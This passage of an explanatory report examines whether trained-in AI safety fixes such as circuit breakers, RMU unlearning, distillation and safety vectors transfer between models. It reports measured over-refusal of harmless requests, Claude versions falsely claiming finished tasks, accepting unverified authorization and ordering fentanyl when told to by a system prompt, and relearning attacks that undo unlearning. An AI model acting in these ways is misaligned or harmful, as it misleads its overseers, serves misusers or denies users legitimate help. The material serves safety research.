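$\mathcal{M}$ is the frozen original model and $\mathcal{M}_{cb}$ is the copy with circuit breakers. $x_s$ is a sample of harmful text, $x_r$ is a sample from the retain set, and $\mathrm{rep}$ is the model's activations, treated as a vector (a list of numbers with a length and a direction). $\|\cdot\|_2$ is a vector's length. The fraction in $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations on harmful text, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative values with zero,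 so training stops turning the harmful activations once they reach a right angle to their old direction. $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the distance between the old and new activations on ordinary text, which training keeps small.

The total loss changes its emphasis as training goes on:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\mathcal{L}_s + c_r\mathcal{L}_r, \qquad c_s = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

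Here $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the total number of steps and $\alpha$ is an overall strength. The weight on breaking harmful activations, $c_s$, starts at $\alpha$ and falls to $\alpha/2$, while the weight on preserving ordinary activations, $c_r$, rises from zero to $\alpha/2$.

Zou and colleagues tried the method on two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The average attack success rate across ten tests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama, and scores for general ability changed little. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) soon argued that Zou and colleagues may have overestimated the method's robustness against attackers who can directly manipulate the model's internal inputs.

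### Unlearning by misdirection

Unlearning is meant to go further and remove the dangerous knowledge, so that even a successful jailbreak would find nothing useful. Li and colleagues proposed a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It has a forget loss for hazardous text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\big\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|_2^2\right]$$

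$D_{\text{forget}}$ is a collection of hazardous documents, $x_f$ is one of them, $L_f$ is its number of tokens and $t$ is one of those tokens. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation vector for $t$ at a chosen layer $\ell$ of the model being trained. $\mathbf{u}$ is a random vector of length 1, which the developer draws once and keeps fixed, and $c$ is a number that scales it. The loss therefore pulls the activations for every token in these documents towards the same arbitrary point. Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that making these activations large in an early layer stops later layers from processing them properly.

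The retain loss holds the model in place elsewhere:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\big\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\big\|_2^2\right]$$

$D_{\text{retain}}$ is a collection of harmless text, $x_r$ is a document from it, and $L_r$ is the document's length in tokens. $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the original model's activation vector at the same layer. The full loss is $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ now only sets the weight of the retain loss. The team found it was enough to update layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it.

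To measure the effect, the team wrote WMDP, a benchmark of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. On the biology questions, RMU reduced the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr from 63.7% to 31.2%. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 30.7% for the larger Yi-34B and from 74.8% to 34.0% for Mixtral. Scores on a broad test of general knowledge dropped by only one or two percentage points, although Zephyr also lost some introductory knowledge of virology and computer security that a student might want.

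### Why the finished change stays with one model

If a second developer added the exact weight changes from one of these experiments to its own model, it would have no reason to expect them to have the intended effect, even if the two models had the same shape.

A much simplified example, a layer whose activations consist of just two numbers, shows why. In model A, text about nerve agents gives roughly (1, 0). Circuit-breaker training finds a weight change that turns this into (0, 1), so the cosine similarity to the original activation falls from 1 to 0. In model B, which another company trained, nerve agent text might give (0, 1) and baking recipes (1, 0). Applying model A's weight change to model B would then disrupt B's answers about baking and could leave its answers about nerve agents intact. Real layers have thousands of numbers, and nothing guarantees that any of them match between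 separately trained models.

A trained-in fix also depends on the layers before the one it edits. If a layer multiplies its input $z$ by weights $W$, after the fix it computes $(W + \Delta W)z$. Training fits $\Delta W$ to correct the output that this particular $W$ produces from this particular $z$. A different model has a different $W$, and its earlier layers produce a different $z$.

RMU must also be trained again for each model. Its target direction $\mathbf{u}$ is random, so another developer could reuse it if their model's layer had the same width, but $\mathbf{u}$ contains no knowledge about safety. The useful part is the weight change that moves the model's activations for virology toward $\mathbf{u}$ and leaves those for cookery alone, and this change depends on where the model represents virology. An engineer can't easily inspect the change and translate it for another model. *Don't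 Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) lists among RMU's limitations that neither model weights nor RMU's changes to them are interpretable by default.

A finished trained-in fix exists only in the weights that training changed, although researchers have looked for ways around this, including distillation, adapters and "safety vectors". The recipe used to make the fix isn't tied to those weights.

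### What a second developer can reuse

Loss functions, training code and datasets are ordinary files. Zou and colleagues published their code, and Li and colleagues released their benchmark, datasets and code. Both teams also moved their own recipes between models, which gives some idea of how much has to change. These are the settings that Zou and colleagues used:

| Setting | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B |
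|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Text | Text | Text and images |
| Strength $\alpha$ | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Layers where the loss applies | 10 and 20 | 10 and 20 | 16 |
| Layers that training can change | 0 to 20 | 0 to 20 | 14 to 16 |
| Retain data | General conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful | The same, plus refusals | Text data plus conversations about images |

The two text models needed nearly the same settings. The settings changed more for LLaVA, which uses a Mistral language model but also accepts images, so in this case a new kind of input mattered more than a new developer.

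The team also had to adjust the training data. Llama-3 already refused many harmful requests, so showing it one could activate the refusal instead of the harmful state they wanted to break. They deleted the requests from some examples and kept only the harmful answers. They also put refusals in the retain set so that training wouldn't damage the model's ability to refuse. When they left those refusals out, the model resisted attacks better but lost some of its general ability.

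A developer adapting one of these recipes would have to make several choices again:

- the layers on which the loss acts, and the layers that training may change;
- the strength of the change, including $c$ in RMU, which must suit the usual size of activations in the chosen layer;
- harmful examples that fit the company's own policy, since circuit breakers protected less well against kinds of harm that were far from their training data;
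- harmless examples, particularly in subjects close to the forbidden ones;
- the point in post-training at which to apply the fix, and how long to train.

Circuit-breaker training did not converge when Zou and colleagues replaced their own loss with the RMU loss. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that RMU also made general usefulness collapse in its tests, although it had done little damage in Li and colleagues' experiments. A published method is a good starting point, but it may not work on a different model or task.

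The developer then has to test the result for side effects as well as safety. Circuit breakers raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral, and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama. Llama had nearly three times as many extra refusals, even though the recipe was almost the same. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that after this type of unlearning, a single token from the forgotten material can make a model misbehave on an otherwise harmless question. This side effect is easier to miss because a general knowledge test might contain few such questions, so a developer would have to test for it deliberately.

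### How well unlearning lasts

Developers often train a model further after its release, and so do outsiders if the weights are public. If later training undoes a fix, someone has to make it again even for the same model. Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their method didn't prevent people from teaching an open model hazardous material again, and later research has mostly confirmed that this weakness is serious.

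In a relearning attack, the attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on a small amount of the forgotten material. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested this on Zephyr, with biology questions from WMDP. It scored unlearning as 1 minus the model's accuracy, so random guessing would score 0.75. NPO, a common unlearning method, scored 0.74 before the attack and 0.49 after three passes through the relearning data. With 60 relearning samples it scored 0.37, equivalent to 63% accuracy. This accuracy is almost exactly what Li and colleagues measured for Zephyr before any unlearning, so 60 samples were apparently enough to undo nearly all of it.

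*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* also proposes a defense, which kept the score at 0.64 under the same attack. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), a technique that targets the minor components of a model's representations made RMU harder to reverse on all three datasets tested. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) offers an explanation for many of the failures. It compared 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. Unlearning survived the attack if it had caused no measurable damage to general performance, but was usually reversible if it had. As little as 0.1% damage could be enough to make the unlearning fragile.

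Most of these encouraging results come from researchers who tested their own method against attacks they chose themselves. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods while varying the attacker's learning rate, the size of each training step. None of the methods prevented relearning when the range of learning rates was wide enough. An attacker can try many learning rates, so a defense that holds at only some of them offers limited protection.

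Unlearning may not remove much knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a paper that found existing unlearning methods no more robust than ordinary safety fine-tuning, because both mostly hide knowledge instead of deleting it. This matters less for a company that keeps its weights private, because outsiders can fine-tune the model only if the company lets them. But the company's own later training could accidentally restore the knowledge, so the company would need to test for it after each update.

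### From one Claude to the next

Anthropic's models are a useful test of how stable trained-in behavior is, because one company trains them all, writes their policies and owns the data. If safety behavior varies even between these models, there is less reason to expect it to carry over to another company's models.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares several recent models on harmful requests in seven languages. Each request is a single message, and the score is the share of answers that don't help with the harm. These results are for the models without a system prompt or the additional production safeguards:

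| Model | Harmless answers | Remaining failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 2.91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 3.33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 3.66% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 94.67% | 5.33% |

The newest model failed almost twice as often as Mythos 5, its direct predecessor. Its margin of error, 0.73 percentage points, is too small to account for the gap.

Most of the difference from Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, and less of it from disordered eating and targeted violence. The new model typically refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. In one case it declined to name an injection dose, then described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic says it grades this test strictly and that many of the failing answers actively discouraged drug use. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside commentary on the system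 card, calls the model "a little worse" on single messages but basically fine.

In longer conversations, Mythos 5.1 scored about as well as Mythos 5 overall. It did worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism, and it sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier. However, it refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's single-message test, whereas Opus 5 refused 0.09%.

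Misaligned behavior also varied between models. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behavior overall than Opus 5, but less than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. It was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't verify, but less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Not every release brings a noticeable shift. When Mythos 5 launched, Anthropic reported that its level of misaligned behavior was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8.

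Outsiders can't tell whether a different base model, different safety data or some other part of training caused the regressions in Mythos 5.1. But the figures show that a developer can't assume a new model will behave as safely as the last one, even with years of experience and its earlier training methods to draw on. Written instructions outside the weights made up for most of the difference. On the Claude.ai website, where the model receives a system prompt with safety instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers 99.53% of the time, compared with 99.54% for Fable 5.

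A mistake in the training of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, shows how much can depend on one dataset. Testers found that versions of the model would follow dangerous instructions if the system prompt told them to. When cast as a shopping assistant for the dark web, for example, the model would order black-market fentanyl and stolen identity information. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes the system card as saying that Anthropic had "mistakenly omitted the only finetuning dataset that included harmful system prompts". According to Fortune (2025), the company said that restoring the dataset had largely solved the problem.

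This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the missing data may not have been the only cause. But Anthropic already had the dataset, so the difficulty was making sure it went into the training run. A developer that has to redo a fix for every model could leave something out each time.

### The reply that developers retrain every model anyway

A developer like Anthropic or OpenAI puts every new model through post-training, whether or not it has a safety fix to add. It already has the staff, the software and much of the data. Adding an existing set of refusal examples to the next run may add very little work or expense, so remaking the fix for each model could be a minor inconvenience.

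The published methods support this reply as far as computing power is concerned. Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers into each of their two text models in 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on a single data-center chip. RMU updates only three layers. A leading model with far more parameters would need more computing power, but probably still much less than its weeks or months of pre-training.

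Testing takes more effort, and even a small update requires some testing. Claude Opus 4.1 was only an incremental improvement on Opus 4, but Anthropic still ran targeted safety evaluations to check that the risks hadn't changed. This is only partly an argument against trained-in fixes, because Anthropic also retested the external safeguards when it moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, including with outside companies. A developer that wants both kinds of protection has to test both.

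Given this reply, a company that trains its own models avoids much of the supposed burden of repeating the fixes for each model. The contrast with external safeguards is also weaker, since a competitor would have to rebuild Constitutional Classifiers too. External safeguards keep an advantage mainly where someone has released a finished guard model.

Post-training helps much less when a problem appears between releases. Anthropic repaired Fable 5's safeguards in under three weeks with a new classifier, but a trained-in repair might have had to wait for the next release. A business that rents access to another company's model can put a filter in front of it right away, but it usually can't change the weights, so it has to wait for the developer to provide a better-trained model.

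## The case that trained-in fixes can be moved too

A developer may be able to transfer safe behavior to its own model by training it to imitate a safer one, even though it can't copy a finished safety fix from one model's weights into an unrelated model. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small open models, and its results are probably the most direct challenge to the premise that a trained-in fix stays with one model.

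The safer model in their experiments is SafeLM-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its makers built safety into pre-training instead of adding it afterwards. They scored web documents for risk, rewrote moderately unsafe ones as safer text with more context, and turned the worst into refusal dialogues or educational articles. Shang and colleagues use the term native safety for safe behavior that a model acquires in pre-training and keeps after later fine-tuning.

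Fine-tuning often undoes ordinary safety training, even when the data is harmless. Shang and colleagues compared SafeLM with SmolLM2-1.7B, a standard model of the same size that had received the same safety post-training. They fine-tuned both on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. SmolLM2's average attack success rate across four sets of harmful requests rose from 2.58% to 14.16%, while SafeLM's rose only from 0.16% to 0.80%.

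However, SafeLM is a poor assistant. It averaged 27.42% on four tests of general ability, against 48.00% for SmolLM2. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 25%, it scored 26.56%. Few companies would want to sell such a model, and pre-training every new model this way would be very expensive. Shang and colleagues therefore used SafeLM only as a teacher for stronger models.

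### How the teacher corrects the student

In on-policy distillation, the student, which is the model that needs the fix, writes its own answer to a prompt from the safety data. The teacher, whose weights stay frozen, processes the same prompt and answer. At each position it computes how probable every possible next token would be if it were writing the answer itself. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimizing

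$$\ell_{\text{on}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{safe}},\; \hat{y} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{l} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_l \,\|\, q_l)\right], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the safety data $D_{\text{safe}}$, and $\hat{y}$ is the answer that the student, with weights $\theta$, generates for it. The student and teacher assign probabilities $p_l(v)$ and $q_l(v)$ to $v$ as the next token at position $l$. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical. To save computation, Shang and colleagues compared the distributions on only the student's 16 most probable tokens at each position.

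Suppose the student is partway through an answer about a weapon, and the next token could begin either an instruction or a refusal. The student gives the instruction a probability of 80% and the refusal 20%, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is then $0.8\ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.9)$, or about 1.36. If training brings the student to 20% and 80%, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

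The alternative, off-policy distillation, trains the student on answers that the teacher wrote. If the teacher refuses immediately, its answers don't show the student how to recover from a bad start, and the student's own answers often start badly. One test request was for tools to collect email addresses from websites. After 250 training steps, the student apologized but then gave information about such tools. By step 500, it refused without recommending any.

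SafeLM's pre-trained version, which serves as the teacher, hasn't learned to follow instructions. To stop the student from losing that skill, Shang and colleagues added ordinary training on example conversations:

$$\ell_{\text{distill}} = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{on}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{util}}$$

The term $\ell_{\text{util}}$ is the error in predicting the example answers, and $\alpha$, set to 0.7, balances the two aims. A 3-billion-parameter student trained without the example conversations became less capable and lost more of its safety in later fine-tuning.

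### Matching different tokenizers

The divergence above requires both models to choose from the same list of tokens. SafeLM and SmolLM2 share a tokenizer, but Meta's Llama models use a different one. SafeLM's tokenizer keeps "ammonium" whole, for example, while Llama's splits it into "ammon" and "ium". If training paired the tokens by position, every pair after that word would cover different text.

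Shang and colleagues used a published method called GOLD to get around this. GOLD first groups tokens so that each group covers the same stretch of text in both models. It then multiplies the probabilities within a group, so the student's probability for "ammonium" is its probability for "ammon" times its probability for "ium" after "ammon". The loss compares the groups:

$$\ell_{\text{GOLD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j \Big(w_1\, D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(\tilde{p}_j^{\,m} \,\|\, \tilde{r}_j^{\,m}\big) + w_2\, D_{\mathrm{ULD}}\big(\tilde{p}_j^{\,u} \,\|\, \tilde{r}_j^{\,u}\big)\Big)\right]$$

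The average is again over safety prompts and the student's answers. $\tilde{p}_j$ and $\tilde{r}_j$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for group $j$. The superscript $m$ marks tokens that both vocabularies contain, and $u$ marks the rest. For shared tokens, GOLD uses $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. For the other tokens, it uses $D_{\mathrm{ULD}}$, which sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest and adds up the differences between the two lists, regardless of which tokens the probabilities belong to. The weight $w_1$ is the share of the teacher's vocabulary that also appears in the student's, and $w_2$ is $1 - w_1$.

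### How much safety reached the students

Shang and colleagues fine-tuned every student on GSM8K and measured attack success before and after:

| Student | Safety training | Attack success before | Attack success after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Ordinary post-training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Distilled from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary post-training | 0.55% | 18.74% | 51.29% |
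| Llama-3.2-3B | Distilled from SafeLM | 1.70% | 11.57% | 51.10% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary post-training | 0.47% | 16.66% | 52.08% |
| Llama-3-8B | Distilled from SafeLM | 0.44% | 11.86% | 54.51% |

All three distilled students kept more of their safety than the ordinarily trained versions, with little or no loss of general ability. The Llama results matter most because SafeLM's makers and Meta trained their models separately, with different tokenizers, and the larger Llama has more than four times as many parameters as SafeLM. A trained-in fix can therefore be moved between unrelated models if the receiving developer is willing to train its model.

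Two further tests on SmolLM2 suggest that the benefit of distillation depends on both a robust teacher and corrections to the student's own answers. When the team used a teacher with only ordinary safety post-training, attack success after fine-tuning was 15.82%. With SafeLM as the teacher but off-policy distillation, which doesn't train on the student's own answers, it was 15.47%. Both students had looked safe before fine-tuning but ended up slightly worse than the version with no distillation. Careful token matching also matters, since attack success on the 3-billion-parameter Llama reached 23.58% when the team paired tokens by position.

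Distillation cut the rise in attack success by 57% for SmolLM2, but by only 46% for the smaller Llama student and 29% for the larger one. Three students are too few to show whether size, a different model family or chance caused this decline, but the results give no reason to expect a large benefit for a model hundreds of times the size of its teacher. These figures are averages over four sets of harmful requests. On one set, JailbreakBench, the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama did worse after fine-tuning than the ordinary version, with 18% attack success against 15%.

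Harmful training data reduced the benefit further. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers, then tested SmolLM2 on a separate set of harmful questions. With no harmful training data, attacks succeeded 21.4% of the time against the distilled version and 38.4% against the ordinary one. With 10% harmful data, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%, and from 20% upwards the two versions did not really differ. The attack success rate for SafeLM itself was still 23.2% with 20% harmful data. Distillation thus passed on protection against accidental damage, such as from a company adapting a model to its own work, but little of SafeLM's resistance to deliberate attempts to train the safety away.

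### Unlearning and images

Shang and colleagues also tried to transfer a gap in knowledge from one model to another. The teacher came from Deep Ignorance, a project whose developers removed hazardous biology from the pre-training data so that the model never learned it. The student was Zephyr-7B, which does have that knowledge. They compared this approach with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text.

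Distillation lowered Zephyr's accuracy on hazardous biology questions less than RMU did, but its effect lasted better when the model was then fine-tuned on mathematics. Accuracy rose from 28.07% to 36.25% in the RMU version, and only from 31.32% to 31.97% in the distilled version. The student had gained much of the teacher's stability, though its accuracy stayed above the teacher's 25.19%.

Distillation reduced general ability more than RMU did. The distilled Zephyr averaged 51.43% on the general tests, against 56.94% for the RMU version, and scored 17.89% on mathematics, against 32.45%. The fine-tuning data also contained no biology, so this test doesn't show whether the distilled student would resist the relearning attacks that easily undo RMU.

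A text-only teacher also helped a model that accepts images. Shang and colleagues distilled SafeLM into Qwen2.5-VL-3B, leaving the part that processes images unchanged. After fine-tuning on science questions, the student answered 8.82% of harmful requests, compared with 33.26% for a version with ordinary safety training. They describe the image and unlearning experiments as initial studies, and each used only one student.

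### Sharing weight changes within a model family

Distillation moves behavior and leaves every weight change behind. Other researchers do reuse weight changes, but only between models that are already closely related.

Many companies fine-tune the same open model for their own purposes, and their versions remain similar internally. In the simplified example of a layer with two numbers, text about nerve agents that produces (1, 0) in the original model will probably produce something close to that in each fine-tuned version. A weight change that disrupts that direction in one version should therefore have much the same effect in another.

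Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, package such a change as an adapter, a set of small matrices that a developer adds to a model's existing weights. They start with a safe model and deliberately weaken the safety of a copy. They then train an adapter that makes the weakened copy behave like the original again, and keep it only in the layers that respond more strongly to harmful text than to ordinary text. To attach the adapter to a fine-tuned model, a developer computes

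$$W_{\text{new}}^{(\ell)} = W_{\text{target}}^{(\ell)} + \alpha_\ell\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}^{(\ell)}$$

for each chosen layer $\ell$. The safety change $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}^{(\ell)}$ stays fixed, and a few safety examples are enough to tune the single number $\alpha_\ell$ that sets its strength.

Wang and colleagues made one adapter for each of five open models and used it on four fine-tuned versions of that model. Fine-tuning had raised the average attack success rate from 32.21% to 39.91%, and the adapters lowered it to 28.44% without hurting accuracy on the new tasks. The drop ranged from 4.4 points for Llama-3-8B to 21.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. On average, the adapters mainly restored the modest safety of the original models.

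The adapters needed very little adjustment, so in this case a developer could copy a trained-in fix unchanged and get most of the benefit. On one set of harmful questions, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B had an average attack success rate of 49.6%. Adding the adapter at its original strength in every chosen layer lowered this to about 36%, and tuning the strengths lowered it to 34.6%.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, got larger reductions, but their fix needed careful adjustment. They train a safe model on harmful answers to get an unsafe one, then subtract the unsafe weights $\theta^*$ from the safe weights $\theta^{\text{sur}}$. The difference is a "safety vector", $\Delta = \theta^{\text{sur}} - \theta^*$. During the harmful training they use a linear approximation of the model, which is meant to keep changes unrelated to safety out of the vector. They then add it to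 each layer $i$ of another model:

$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \theta_i + \alpha\, e^{-s_i}\Delta_i, \qquad \alpha = \beta\,\frac{\|\Delta^{\text{SFT}}\|}{\|\Delta\|}$$

$\Delta^{\text{SFT}}$ is the total change that fine-tuning made to the receiving model. $\alpha$ scales the safety vector in proportion to that change, and $\beta$ sets the ratio. The score $s_i$ measures how much the safety change overlaps with the fine-tuning in layer $i$. More overlap makes $e^{-s_i}$ smaller, so the safety vector has less effect where it might damage the model's new skills.

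Wu and colleagues tested the method on three public models built on Llama 3 8B. When they changed only some of the feed-forward layers, the share of unsafe answers fell from 80.2% to 1.9% for a coding model, from 47.1% to 0.6% for a mathematics model and from 8.3% to 0.2% for a medical model. The coding model lost three percentage points on its coding tests, and the other two lost almost nothing. But when the team added the vector to the coding model without scaling, the unsafe share stayed at about 80%.

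These three models show that a trained-in fix can pass between organizations as a file of weight changes if they build on the same base model. The receiving developer doesn't have to reveal its training data, but whoever applies the fix needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues had to make new vectors for Qwen and Mistral models because each vector fits only one architecture. Their claim that the method works across architectures therefore applies only to the procedure for making vectors.

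Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, offer a possible explanation of why such vectors survive fine-tuning. They found that the part of a model's internal space that matters for safety stays fairly stable while the model learns a new task. Their fix adds back only the part of the safety vector that lies in this space. After Llama 3.1 8B learned to classify news articles, it refused only 12% of one set of harmful questions. With the fix, it refused all of them, and its classification accuracy fell only from 86% to 85%. An older method that added the whole vector reduced accuracy to 69%.

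### A fix computed from the model itself

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, avoid the need for matching models by not moving any weights. Their method, rank-one safety injection, strengthens a tendency to refuse that the model already has. They run 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions through the model and record its activations at one layer. The average for harmful instructions, $\mu$, minus the average for harmless ones, $\nu$, gives a direction $s = \mu - \nu$. They scale this to length 1, call it $\hat{s}$, and change the weight matrices that feed the model's main stream of activations:

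$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^{T}$$

$\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The method involves no fine-tuning and adds only a rank-one matrix, which can only push the activations along the direction $\hat{s}$, whatever the input.

Abu Shairah and colleagues used the same procedure on nine models from four developers. All nine refused more harmful requests afterward, with the largest increase in Yi-6B-Chat, from 81.3% to 99.5%. Scores for general ability changed little, but the share of harmless requests that the smallest model answered fell by 7.2 percentage points. Jailbreaks remained a serious problem for some models. On one difficult test, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-3B fell from 93.7% but was still 61.5%.

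The recipe fails if the model has no refusal tendency to strengthen. Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried it on Dolphin models, whose makers had trained them to ignore safety rules. For the Dolphin version of Qwen2.5-3B, they had to add a system prompt instructing the model to reject harmful requests before measuring the direction. Safe responses rose from 50% to 86%, and the model no longer needed the prompt afterwards. When they measured the direction without the prompt, the method lowered safe responses to 33.6%.

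The methods place different conditions on the two models. Hidden size in this table is how many numbers each activation vector contains:

| Method | Hidden size | Architecture | Tokenizer | Teacher's probabilities | Prompts and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Can differ | Can differ | Must match | Needed throughout training | Safety prompts and example conversations |
| On-policy distillation with GOLD | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ | Needed throughout training | Safety prompts and example conversations |
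| SafeGene | Must match | Must match | The same in practice | Needed only to make the adapter | Safety data to make the adapter, and a few examples for each new model |
| EnchTable | Must match | Must match | The same in practice | Not needed | Harmful answers to make the vector |
| Rank-one injection | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ | No teacher | 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions |

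### Rerunning somebody else's recipe

Reusing published training data requires even less of the receiving model. Shang and colleagues took the ordinary safety training in their comparison from SafeLM, which had used three public datasets: UltraChat, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. They ran this post-training on SmolLM2 and both Llama models, and it worked on all three at first, although the protection wore off quickly in each. WildGuardMix comes from the team behind the guard model WildGuard, so the same public data can help to build either type of safeguard.

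A written constitution is even easier to pass on. Shang and colleagues describe related methods in which a model acts as its own teacher while following a constitution or a safety prompt, so the developer needs only the document, not another company's model. But this training can't make a model much safer than it already is with the instructions in its prompt, so a weak model gains less from a good constitution than a strong one does.

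All of this is rebuilding, as it would be with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, so trained-in fixes are at no obvious disadvantage here.

### Automating the repair

A developer may not much mind rebuilding a fix for every model if AI agents can do most of the work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to correct safety failures with little human help. In the paper's experiments, the agent reduced political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Its code is public, so other developers could use it on their own models.

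In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a more ambitious system on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Versions of Claude, acting as researchers, proposed training methods and data and tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once without losing much general ability. According to Anthropic, Claude found fixes for all ten problems. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude hadn't seen and on Petri, a tool that tests for misalignment in long simulated conversations.

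The methods remained effective on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had worked with. This result is the most relevant to moving a fix because a developer could have agents search for a method on a small, cheap model and then apply it to a bigger one. The result doesn't show whether the same method would work on another company's model.

The study also compared Claude with people. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the study, reports that 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks. Their methods did worse than the best automated ones, and giving the automated researchers the humans' ideas as a starting point didn't help. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the safety gap, compared with 20% for the humans.

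This comparison favors the automated researchers, because they could test an idea, see the score and try again, while the humans had to produce a method in one attempt. The 85% therefore reflects many rounds of testing as well as good ideas, and human researchers with the same opportunity might have closed much more of the gap. This matters less to a developer that just wants the repair done, because agents can run more rounds than most human teams have time for.

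The more serious difficulty is knowing whether a repair has worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice. This could happen even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work, because alignment research includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Developers would then be confident in a model that wasn't aligned.

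Chen and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by choosing failures that public benchmarks already measure, and they reduced it further by testing the fixes on benchmarks and audits that the agents hadn't optimized for. For failures of this kind, automation weakens the objection to rebuilding fixes for each model. A developer could reuse someone else's benchmark, which is easy to share because it is mostly text, and have agents find a fix that suits its own model. If nobody knows how to measure a failure, the agents would have nothing reliable to optimize, and repeating the work for each model could repeat the same hidden error.

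Automation should also make external safeguards easier to rebuild. Agents that can generate training data for a refusal and test the result could presumably do the same for a classifier. So even if automation makes trained-in fixes much easier to spread, it may not narrow the difference in how easily the two kinds of safeguard move between models.

### What another company would have to share

The evidence for moving trained-in fixes comes mostly from small models. Shang and colleagues' student models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in the experiments on adapters, safety vectors and rank-one injection had 24 billion. Leading companies' models are probably much larger and go through far more post-training, which might weaken a distilled fix or make it unnecessary. Shang and colleagues also used only one safety-pretrained teacher in their main experiments, because few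 such models exist, and another teacher might do better or worse.

Most of these experiments measure refusals of harmful requests, so they test protection against misuse. A model could do very well on them and still deceive its developer or exceed its authority while working as an agent. The automated research on deception and sycophancy is more relevant to misalignment, but it transferred a training method to larger models rather than one model's good behavior to another.

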